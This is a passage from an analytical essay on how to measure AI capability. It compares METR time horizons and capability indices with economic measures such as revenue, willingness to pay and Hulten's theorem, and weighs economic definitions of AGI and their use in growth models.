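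A system with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, and each doubling isn't necessarily an equal step in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with the time people need. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could also be uneven among longer tasks.

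### How a straight line becomes an exponential

The ECI and the time horizon mostly agree about which models are better. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts its time horizon quite well (R² = 0.85) through the formula

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58).

The scores here are on the original scale, before Epoch AI rescaled them for the published index. The table applies the formula to three OpenAI models.

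| Model | Capability score | Gain in score | Time horizon from the formula | Gain in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.49 | 23 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.56 | 181 minutes | 158 minutes |

Scores rose about as much from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, but the time horizon rose by eight times as many minutes. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, which appears as a straight line on a graph of scores and as 7.6-fold annual growth on a graph of time horizons. The two graphs could both be accurate, yet a reader would conclude from the first that AI capability is growing steadily and from the second that it is growing exponentially.

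Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in AI time horizons has more to do with people than with AI. In studies of human test-taking, the time people need tends to rise exponentially with a task's difficulty. If that pattern holds, steady progress in the difficulty that AI can handle would produce exponential growth in minutes. METR's scores are consistent with this, since each additional 6% of its tasks that a model completes corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

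Another possible reading of the same numbers is that time matters, and that steady gains on a test hide exponential gains in ability. Lewis accepts that this reading is possible but argues that it has odd consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, the 426-minute increase between them was a greater advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5.

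Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair. The lower end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is only 318 minutes, which would make the step tiny. Measured by the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time, the step is about 40% as large as all the earlier growth combined. But the oddity doesn't depend on one noisy estimate, because any quantity that more than doubles grows by more than it had in its entire history. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all the growth before it.

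Measuring capability by revenue has the same problem as measuring it in minutes. If a firm's AI revenue more than doubles after a new release, then capability measured by revenue has also risen by more than in all the years before. That is unremarkable as a claim about sales, but as a claim about intelligence it is no easier to believe than the version in minutes. Defining capability by economic value is therefore acceptable only to people who are willing to let "capability" mean something closer to sales.

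### Why money might be the least bad measure

Some measures of ability have meaningful units. In chess, a player's strength can be expressed so that doubling it doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. One can score test questions the same way, treating each correct answer as a win. But Lewis argues that being good at mathematics is not the same thing as answering test questions, whereas being good at chess is almost the same thing as winning at it. A model that beats another on 99.9% of programming problems isn't a thousand times better at programming.

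Interpreting a test score relies on two links, one from the score to the ability the test is meant to measure, and one from that ability to what we care about. Both links can be loose if we only want a ranking. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. We could conclude that the first is 50% better only if both links were almost exact.

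Money makes the second link shorter because many people already care about economic effects. Lewis writes that it is unclear whether anyone should care that the ECI has reached 300, but that a doubling of unemployment would obviously matter. An earlier essay on the same forum, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, also recommends looking at usage, economic impact and willingness to pay, which it says are slower to appear and harder to measure than benchmark scores but generally more meaningful.

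Lewis considers a compromise, which is to use the time horizon as a proxy for economic usefulness. The evidence for this is weak, though it has some logic: employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. While time horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of programmers found effects on their speed ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Lewis also thinks AI agents have since transformed programming, yet the time horizon stayed on its trend while this happened. If useful work depends so loosely on the time horizon, minutes are a much less appealing unit for measuring capability.

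Money is an imperfect measure too. AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is hard to see, so the same systems would appear more or less capable depending on the economic indicator used. Statisticians also have to decide how to compare the value of products whose quality and price both change. Lewis concludes only that money is the least bad measure, because it lets us avoid asking what AI capability really is. Lewis suggests answering narrower questions where possible, and leaves open that a better theory could one day provide a proper scale, as physics eventually did for temperature.

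This is a good argument for reporting economic measures. It is a much weaker argument for defining capability by economic value and then using that definition in a model where algorithms and compute produce capability.

### What economists learned from children's test scores

Anchoring children's test scores to adult outcomes solves part of the same problem. Suppose one child's reading score rises from 40 to 50 and another's from 80 to 90. The scores alone don't show whether the two children learned the same amount. But if adults who scored 50 as children completed half a year more schooling than those who scored 40, the first gain counts as half a year of schooling.

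Flavio Cunha, James Heckman and Susanne Schennach used this method in *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation* (2010) to study how far later investment in children can make up for a poor start. The answer would have depended on the arbitrary scale of the test scores, so they tied the scale to adult outcomes such as completed schooling. They concluded that, for most kinds of disadvantage, it is best to invest relatively more in early childhood.

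Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed how much a finding can depend on the test scale in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013). Researchers had reported that the reading gap between black and white American children widens in the first years of school. Using the same children's answers, Bond and Lang stretched and compressed the test scales in plausible ways that preserved every child's rank. In one national survey, this could make the gap narrow instead of widen, and in another it greatly reduced the widening.

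In *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2018), Bond and Lang anchored each score in each grade to the average schooling that children with that score eventually completed. They also corrected for measurement error, which is large in tests of young children. They found no racial component in how the gap developed between kindergarten and seventh grade, and socioeconomic differences explained most or all of the gap. The new scale was not the only change from earlier studies, and Bond and Lang think that measurement error in the early grades probably explains why those studies found a widening gap.

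Anchoring to years of schooling gave these economists a unit that means the same at every age, but because that unit measures schooling, it does not establish equal steps of reading ability. Anchoring to earnings could produce different steps and a different gap. Freyberger's warning about scale restrictions that look harmless applies here too.

Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as a case of "capability anchoring", with human time as the anchor. Researchers first use AI systems' results to estimate how hard each task is and how able each system is. They then estimate how difficulty depends on the anchor, and use that relationship to express each system's ability in the anchor's units. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses a similar relationship in reverse to predict, from AI models' results, how long new tasks would take people, so that researchers don't have to time people for every benchmark.

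Nguyen and Fithian also list conditions for the result to be meaningful. Among them, the anchor must predict which tasks are hard for AI, and equal steps on it should mean the same thing everywhere, unless researchers can correct for the difference. The time humans take predicts difficulty well overall on METR's software tasks, but they cite other work in which it predicted difficulty poorly on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

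Dollars could serve as the anchor in the same way. Someone would score AI systems on tests, estimate the economic value that goes with each score, and then report capability in dollars. The footnote's shortcut skips the test scores and measures capability directly in dollars, so it never produces the curve that connects scores to value. A forecaster needs that curve to estimate how much output will rise as AI models improve.

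The curve would also be harder to estimate for AI than for children. Bond and Lang could follow children with known scores until they finished their education. By the time an AI model's effect on output is visible, newer models have often replaced it, and prices and business practices have changed.

### Defining capability by human cognition

Another approach avoids economic value. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. The list has ten parts, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory and speed, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and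 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are describing human-level AI, and that their score is not meant to predict automation or economic effects. This lets them identify weaknesses that may not show up in revenue. For example, a company can sell a system that forgets everything between conversations, and its customers may work around the problem by supplying the same documents every time. The system might be highly capable when measured by economic value, even though it lacks one of the ten basic abilities in the cognitive definition.

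The scale doesn't provide the missing unit, though. The equal weights are a choice, and nothing shows that ten points for speed represent as much capability as ten points for mathematics. A model at 60% isn't twice as capable as one at 30%. The scale also stops at 100%, the level of the well-educated adult, so a growth model couldn't use it for AI that keeps improving beyond that point. It is better suited to its original purpose of measuring how much of the human range AI systems cover.

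Hendrycks and colleagues decide in advance which abilities to count. The alternative is to infer the number of separate abilities from test results, usually with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind the correlations among many scores. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a team that also prefers to define abilities in advance, objects that benchmark collections are too narrow for this. It also says that believing language models have only one to three underlying abilities is inconsistent with believing that they are surprisingly good at some things and bad at others.

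### Do economic benchmarks measure a separate ability?

If broad capability is a distinct property of AI systems, tests of paid work might show it. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, looked for it in the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The July 2026 data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each of which is one model at one level of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks stand in for economic work: GDPval, which consists of professional tasks; Terminal-Bench, in which models complete tasks using a computer's command line; and two τ-Bench suites, which test the use of tools over several steps. Zhu's main tests use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

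Zhu first tested whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own, and found that they didn't. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on all the others, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the rule Zhu had fixed in advance for choosing the number of factors selected one. It still selected one after Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The economic benchmarks did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, but the rule didn't support using three.

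For the second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Ridge regression, a linear method, predicted best. With it, a simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically clear improvement. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well, the simple average predicted better than the three factors.

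With the linear method, three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by a slightly larger margin on average. A single index misses something about AI models in general, and this result does not show that the missing part is a separate economic ability. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would have been a sharper test.

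On present benchmarks, a general index already contains most of the information in the economic ones, which is mildly discouraging for someone who thinks of broad capability (C2) as a skill that tests can detect. However, the sample is small, and the economic benchmarks are imperfect proxies for C2. Terminal-Bench, for example, tests work similar to the programming used in AI research, so it is also close to measuring narrow capability (C1).

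The result also doesn't show whether C1 and C2 will grow together, because a correlation doesn't measure how far one quantity moves when another does. If C2 were always the square root of C1, their logarithms would be perfectly correlated, yet doubling C1 would raise C2 by only 41%. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two because better algorithms might one day raise C1 much more than C2. A snapshot of models whose makers were improving everything at once can't rule this out. Release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor.

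Broad AI capability defined by economic value is a different quantity from benchmark performance, because two models with identical scores can differ in price and in how many people use them.

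## Which economic value should the definition use?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest defining broad capability (C2) by its economic value, but that could mean the output an economy actually gains from AI, the output it would gain if people used AI wherever that was profitable, the revenue of AI firms, the amount users would be willing to pay, or the cost of the human work that AI replaces. These quantities can differ by a factor of a hundred for the same system, and one can rise while another falls.

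### Five values for one system

A hypothetical AI system drafts wills for $5 each, as well as a lawyer does, and costs almost nothing to run. Lawyers charge $200 per will and drafted 500,000 a year before the system came out. This year 100,000 people use it, 40,000 of whom would otherwise have gone to a lawyer. The other 60,000 would have had no will, and would pay at most $30 for one.

| Economic value | Amount per year | Where the figure comes from |
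|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.5 million | 100,000 wills at $5 |
| Human work replaced | $8 million | 40,000 wills at $200 |
| Users' willingness to pay | $9.8 million | 40,000 wills at $200 and 60,000 at $30 |
| Output actually gained | between almost nothing and about $8 million | depends on whether the lawyers find other work |
| Output gained if people used it wherever profitable | about $100 million | all 500,000 clients switch, and the lawyers find other work |

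If Y is GDP, the relevant figure is the output actually gained. Measuring it means comparing GDP with what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. The gain also depends on people who never use the system. If the displaced lawyers quickly find equally well-paid work, the economy gets the wills plus $8 million of other services, but if they find no work, it gets little more than it had before. The same software would count as more capable in a country where displaced workers find new jobs quickly, and a system that its developer never released wouldn't count as capable at all.

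To remove the effect of slow adoption, the definition could use what output would be if everyone used AI wherever it was profitable. But that output has to be estimated rather than observed, and the estimate depends on wages. An AI system that costs $30 an hour to run is worth using where people earn $60 an hour for the same work but not where they earn $10, even though its work is equally good in both places.

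Revenue is the easiest value to observe, because firms record it. But a developer who gives a model away earns nothing from it, however useful it is. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI firms' revenue is probably only a small share of the value they create. They also consider defining Y as a firm's whole budget for data, compute and researchers. But investors supply most of that money, so if they became more optimistic, the measured capability of existing models would rise even though the models hadn't changed.

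Users' willingness to pay is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by the value of a product. Economists can estimate it with choice experiments, or use them to estimate how much money people would need in return for giving the product up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, made the second kind of estimate for AI chatbots and found that the benefit to users is much larger than the firms' revenue. Such estimates depend on what alternatives people have. Someone with two equally good chatbots would give up either one for almost nothing, even if losing both would do them great harm. A small improvement in skill can also add a lot of value. In a review of ways to measure AI agents, METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

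The cost of the human work replaced is easy to calculate from wages and hours, but it changes whenever wages do. If competition leads the lawyers to cut their price to $100, the figure falls from $8 million to $4 million. It is also easy to include work that nobody would have bought from a person. At the lawyers' original price, all 100,000 wills come to $20 million, about twice what the users would pay for them.

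Y ∝ C2 is true by definition only if the value that defines C2 is the same quantity as Y. Only revenue and actual output can meet that condition. With any of the others, the shortcut is again a claim about the world. Output is proportional to potential output, for instance, only if people always realise the same share of the potential. In the example, the economy gains at most about 8% of what it could. If twice as many of the lawyers' clients switch next year, the gain doubles, although the system and what it could contribute stay the same.

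### Economic definitions of advanced AI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition uses economic value only to select which work counts, then compares performance on that work. It leaves out cost, so a system that outperformed people at most jobs but cost ten times their wages would still qualify.

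Some people think AGI makes sense only as an economic term. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that "general intelligence" is an outdated scientific concept, like phlogiston. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* largely agrees about the science, but compares AGI to a word processor. "Word processor" doesn't name a single scientific capability either, but people know what one is for, and word processors transformed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. In this sense, AGI is a machine that can do enough tasks that people use it instead of hiring someone.

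A contract needs a more definite standard than conversation does. Under their original partnership, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' attempts to define that moment. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

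Profit is an odd measure of what a machine can do. Ten firms with equally capable systems might compete so hard that none ever makes $100 billion, while a firm with a weaker system and no rivals does. And the threshold came from the terms OpenAI had given its early investors, so if it had promised them half as much, AGI would have required half the profit.

The threshold no longer seems to have any contractual force. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and in February 2026 they stated that the contractual definition hadn't changed. Microsoft (2026) announced another amendment on 27 April. OpenAI's revenue-share payments will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence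 is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

Other definitions use economic growth. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions, includes one that requires the world economy to grow by 10% a year, which it traces to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from roughly 0.1% to 1% a year. With growth now at 2% to 3%, a tenfold increase would mean 20% to 30%. Because Cotra's definition doesn't require people to actually use the software that widely, AI could meet it while the economy grew at its usual pace, which Nadella's definition rules out.

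All these definitions set a threshold that AI either meets or doesn't, but a growth model needs a quantity that can rise gradually. Tom Davidson comes closer to one in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measures AI by the percentage of cognitive tasks it could readily perform, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Cognitive" covers everything that people could do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical repair. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised it.

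Davidson considered using growth rates instead, such as the time it takes GDP growth to go from 5% to 30% a year. Growth rates are easy to measure, but AI capabilities might improve very rapidly while bottlenecks limit or delay the effect on GDP. On Davidson's scale, AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP. World GDP is about $100 trillion and workers receive about half of it, so 20% of their share is $10 trillion. Davidson describes this estimate as rough. It is a bit high because many tasks are partly physical, but cheap AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced, which would raise the figure.

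Davidson also distinguishes what AI could perform from what it could automate. To automate a task, AI has to be good enough at it, and there must be enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it now. A chip shortage would therefore reduce what AI could automate, along with every measure based on total economic value, without making any system worse at its work.

### When machines make work cheap

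In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2024) objects to economic definitions because which work is valuable keeps changing. He argues that once a technology outperforms people at some kind of work, that work becomes less valuable, and people find other work that is valuable. A thousand years ago, when most people farmed, a person could hardly have imagined a rheumatologist or a software developer. Togelius thinks it preposterous to claim that any technology would outperform people at whatever work they invent in response to it.

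For example, suppose 60 of an economy's 100 workers grow food and 40 make other things. Each produces one unit a year, and each unit sells for $1. Then machines that cost almost nothing take over nine tenths of the farm work. People don't want more food, so six workers stay on the farms and 54 leave to make other things. The economy now produces 60 units of food and 94 units of everything else. At the old prices, this output is worth $154, up from $100. But each unit of food now takes a tenth of the labour it used to, so competition cuts its price to 10 cents, and the whole harvest sells for $6.

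Whether the machines took over most of the economically valuable work depends on which prices are used. They did 54% of it at the old prices, which meets the definition. They fall short at the new prices, because all of farming then makes up only 6% of the economy.

The objection mostly does not apply to total output. The 54 extra units of other goods count in full, and output rises by 54% as long as statisticians correct for the fall in food prices. The objection does apply to measures of the value of the machines' own work, such as revenue or the cost of replacing them with people at current prices. An AI system that makes a whole industry's products cheap could score lower on these measures every year.

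One reply is to fix the weights at a base year, as Davidson does. ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, discusses this choice with another forum user, robo. ParrotRobot prefers to ask what share of valuable work AI could do after the economy has adjusted. More than half of England's people once worked in agriculture, but it would make no sense to say that farm machines perform half of today's economic value. Robo replies that values from before the economy adjusts are more informative. If someone in 1800 could phone 2025 and ask how much of the economy consists of mechanised farming or top hats, both answers would be tiny, and the caller would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

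ParrotRobot answers that base-year weights have an odd consequence of their own. Ordinary software might automate half of today's tasks over 50 years. That would count as AGI under base-year weights, though it would feel like normal economic growth to the people living through it. I think both are right about something, because robo is asking how much a technology changes the world people live in now, while ParrotRobot is asking how much is left for people to do afterwards. For a growth projection, robo's question is more useful.

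Still, fixing the weights has drawbacks, several of which Davidson acknowledges. A task that didn't exist in the base year has no weight, so being able to do it adds nothing to AI's measured capability. The choice of year can also reverse the ranking of two technologies. Togelius imagines taking a large language model to the distant past, along with a computer and a big battery. The model couldn't sow, milk or harvest, and the economy could support only a few people whose job was to give advice. A plough would therefore rank as more capable than the model if the definition used the values of that time.

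A share of tasks also leaves out how cheaply AI does them, and it can't exceed 100%. Suppose that new machines in the farming economy later take over nine tenths of the other work too. By base-year weights, the share of work that machines do rises from 54% to 90%, an increase of two thirds. Output at the old prices rises from $154 to $1,000, more than sixfold, because each of the 94 workers outside farming now produces ten units. Base-year weights keep the target fixed, but the definition no longer guarantees that output is proportional to capability.

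### The charge of circularity

If broad capability means whatever raises output, nobody could discover that capability fails to raise output. Suppose a forecaster predicts that next year's more capable models will make the economy grow faster, and growth stays the same. The forecaster can answer that the models weren't more capable after all, so no result would count against the prediction.

In the 1950s, the economist Joan Robinson raised a related objection to measuring capital by its value. Economists explained the rate of profit partly by the amount of capital in the economy. Capital consists of different things, such as looms, ships and warehouses, so economists usually added them up by their value in money. But a machine's value depends on the rate of profit. A machine that earns $100 a year forever is worth $2,000 if investors require a return of 5%, and $1,000 if they require 10%.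 Economists were therefore using the rate of profit to measure the amount of capital, which they then used to explain the rate of profit.

Systems that write code, read scans and draft wills also have no common unit, and their value depends on the wages, prices and habits of the economy around them. But the circularity matters less here than in Robinson's case, because C2 leads only to output in the split model. Defining C2 by economic value makes it a second name for output, so one could delete it and draw an arrow straight from algorithms to output without changing the model's predictions.

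A definition of this kind can still organise a model if another link in the model can be tested. If capability is measured in money, "capability raises output" is true by definition. But "doubling training compute raises capability by 10%" could turn out to be false, since someone could measure the effect and find that it was 2%, or that it shrank with every doubling. Temperature once had a similar status. A thermometer maker could define a degree by the expansion of mercury, but people still had to discover how much heat it took to warm a litre of water by one degree.

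This reply is sound, but it requires an estimate that doesn't exist yet. The available estimates are for benchmark scores. To study the link to output, Cunningham and colleagues would like data on which tasks people use AI for, connected to the output of firms or industries and tracked as models improve.

There may be an easier way to put a price on capability. Instead of asking what a better model adds to output, one can ask how many extra copies of the old model would be equally useful. For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues treat the effective amount of AI labour as

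C^γ × K,

where K is the compute that runs the models and γ says how much a gain in capability is worth in terms of extra compute. On the exp(ECI) scale, they arrive at a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. One more index point is then worth as much as 16% to 35% more compute for running models. A buyer could turn that into dollars without knowing anything about GDP, and experiments could prove it wrong. The figure is shaky, since it combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models, and some problems are beyond an older model no matter how many copies of it one runs.

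### Pricing an AI agent against a person

In July 2026 researchers at METR proposed to price AI by the task, with human work as the comparison. Their method suits problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. Let s_A(x) be the score an AI agent reaches after x dollars of spending, and s_H(x) the score people reach for the same money. Spending includes wages, the cost of running the agent and the cost of experiments. Reading the human curve backwards, s_H⁻¹(s) is what it would cost people to reach the score s. The saving from using the agent is

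saving = max over x ≥ 0 of [s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x].

Spending x dollars on the agent produces a score that people would have charged some amount to reach. The saving is that amount minus x, for the x that makes the difference largest. The table shows a hypothetical agent on a problem where people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

| Spent on the agent | Improvement | Human cost of the same improvement | Human cost minus agent cost | Human cost divided by agent cost |
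|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.7% | $1,750 | $1,250 | 3.5 |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | $2,500 | $1,500 | 2.5 |
| $2,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | $1,000 | 1.5 |
| $3,250 | 1.3% | $3,250 | $0 | 1.0 |

Of these four budgets, $1,000 is the best, so the saving is $1,500. Beyond $1,000, another dollar achieves more if it is spent on a person, so a sensible buyer would switch. A buyer who kept paying the agent would still get more than a person would have achieved for the same money, until total spending reached $3,250 and the two were equal. METR calls this point the expenditure horizon. METR (2026) considers the saving a somewhat better reflection of economic value, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

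METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two prolific contestants and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each entry to work out that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had six AI models try to improve a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

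GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made an improvement of about 1% and had an expenditure horizon of $2,300, while Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5% and had a horizon of $3,300. People could have produced Opus 4.8's improvement for about $3,750, so using the model saved less than that. For comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000. The contest's maintainer would also have accepted only 50% to 60% of the two models' speed-up, and described much of their work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". A price based on the score alone would therefore overstate what the work was worth to the maintainer.

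The results depend heavily on what human work costs. If people needed only $1,000 for a 1% improvement, the expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120. If they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. A tenfold increase in the price of human work therefore raises the same agent's horizon by a factor of 120. At the lowest price, GPT-5.5 even has a slightly higher horizon than Opus 4.8. METR argues in defence that any fixed standard allows comparisons between models, and that their order stays roughly the same.

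The expenditure horizon also stops working as a measure if an agent beats people at every budget, because the two curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value. The ratio in the last column of the table still works, but it depends on the score one picks. For a small improvement, a person costs 3.5 times as much as the hypothetical agent, but for a large one the agent is no cheaper. None of these figures covers people and AI working together, which may produce much of the value.

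METR's approach is less circular than the shortcut, though, because researchers calculate the saving from measured scores and costs, without using GDP. This leaves open whether models trained with more compute bring larger savings, and whether larger savings raise output.

Putting a price on broad capability would require such measurements for many kinds of work. The speedrun is AI research, so its results are about narrow capability (C1). The saving on each task would also have to be multiplied by the number of times people buy it. People buy more of a task when it gets cheaper, so we would again have to choose between old and new weights. As with the lawyers and their wills, a saving adds to output only if the people it frees find other work.

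## When would output rise in proportion to capability?

Researchers can measure broad AI capability (C2) without using prices, for example by the share of tasks AI systems can do or by how much work they finish with given inputs. If capability is measured this way, a small improvement in AI raises output in proportion only if the activities that AI improves make up nearly all of GDP. For a large improvement, these activities also have to remain nearly all of GDP as AI gets better, and in most economic models they don't.

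### Small improvements and Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten worked out how productivity improvements in separate parts of an economy add up. Under perfect competition, a small improvement in one activity changes total output by

change in output (%) = (the activity's sales ÷ GDP) × change in its productivity (%).

Productivity is how much an activity produces from the same inputs. If an AI service has sales worth 1% of GDP and becomes 10% more productive, total output rises by about 0.1%. For total output to rise by 10%, the service's sales would have to be about as large as GDP.

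With perfect competition, every buyer values one more unit of a good at its price, so an improvement that yields 10% more of the good is worth 10% of its sales. The improvement may also lead some workers and machines to move elsewhere, but they were already equally valuable in every use, so small moves add no further value.

When AI improves an activity without being sold as part of it, AI companies' sales are the wrong figure to use. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that if a technology makes one group of workers more productive, the relevant figure is those workers' pay as a share of GDP. Suppose programmers' pay is 2% of GDP and AI makes them 10% more productive. GDP then rises by 0.2%, even if AI companies earn almost nothing from the improvement.

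Sales also include what firms sell to each other, so total sales exceed GDP. If they are twice GDP, a 1% improvement in every activity raises GDP by 2%, because a bakery, for example, gains both from its own improvement and from cheaper flour. A technology that improved all production could therefore raise output more than proportionally.

To use a benchmark score in Hulten's formula, someone first has to find out how much a higher score raises productivity. If one more ECI point made an activity with a 1% share 20% more productive, output would rise by 0.2%.

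The theorem also fails in some conditions that are common among AI firms. Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that when firms have market power, prices no longer equal costs and sales no longer show what extra production is worth. The theorem also assumes smooth changes, but new firms and products arrive all at once. In Belgian data, manufacturers' unit costs fell by about 0.3% for each 1% of suppliers they gained, when under perfect competition they should not have fallen at all. A first-of-its-kind AI product starts with no sales, so the formula would miss its effect entirely.

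### Large improvements change the share

Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production to show that Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so by the theorem a 1% loss of productivity in either one does the same damage. But losing half its electricity would hurt a country far more than losing half of Walmart. As a change in productivity gets larger, the activity's share of GDP changes, and so does the effect of each further 1% change in productivity.

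Baqaee reports that as oil supply fell, oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so an equal loss of supply in 1980 would have done four times as much damage as in 1972. Accounting for this change in share nearly triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output, from 0.23% to 0.61%. Conversely, when improvements make an essential good plentiful, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and gain less from the next improvement.

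This result gives an economic meaning to S2, the change in the elasticity of output to broad capability as algorithms improve. If C2 is the productivity of the activity AI performs, that elasticity is the activity's share of GDP. S2 is negative if the share falls as algorithms improve, zero if it stays the same and positive if it rises. If the share is constant but below 100%, S2 is zero, but output rises less than proportionally with C2.

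Whether the share rises or falls depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other goods or tasks can replace the one that AI improves. In the table, an AI activity starts at 10% of GDP, everything else stays the same and no workers change jobs.

| Productivity of the AI activity | Output if substitution elasticity is 0.5 | Output if it is 1 | Output if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
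| 2 times as high | +5% | +7% | +8% |
| 10 times as high | +10% | +26% | +48% |
| 100 times as high | +11% | +58% | +261% |
| Share of GDP after the 100-fold rise | 0.1% | 10% | 53% |

The choice of elasticity makes little difference to output when capability doubles, but a large difference when it improves a hundredfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can't rise by more than 11%, however good the AI becomes. At 2, people keep shifting their spending towards the improved activity, so its share approaches 100% and output comes closer to rising in proportion to capability.

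The left column has the same structure as the earlier example, in which human-only work limits output and S2 falls towards −1 as AI improves. Baqaee and Farhi's formulas show that, at this elasticity, the share falls only half as fast if workers can move freely to the activities that haven't improved. So S2 depends on the labor market as well as on AI.

Studies that Baqaee and Farhi cite find that the elasticity between industries is well below one, and sometimes close to zero in the short run. But customers can easily switch between firms within an industry, so one AI company's revenue could rise in proportion to the quality of its models, or faster, as it wins customers from rivals. This wouldn't be evidence that GDP would also rise in proportion, since much of the company's new revenue would have gone to its rivals.

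Low substitution has held back growth before. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that it reduced cumulative US productivity growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, because spending moved towards industries where productivity grew slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

### Capability as a share of tasks

So far AI has got better at a fixed set of activities, but it also takes on new ones. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model this by treating GDP as a combination of many tasks:

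Y = (∫₀¹ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

X_i is the amount of task i that the economy completes, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ below one, every task is essential, and no amount of one makes up for a lack of another. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do a share s of them. Let L be the number of workers and K the amount of AI labor, counted in human workers. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes

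1/Y = s²/K + (1 − s)²/L.

1/Y can be read as the time it takes to make one unit of output, with the times for all tasks added up. If AI can do half the tasks and AI labor is unlimited, those tasks take no time, which cuts the total in half. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, which then have twice as many workers each and take half as long. The total time falls to a quarter, so output is four times the human-only level.

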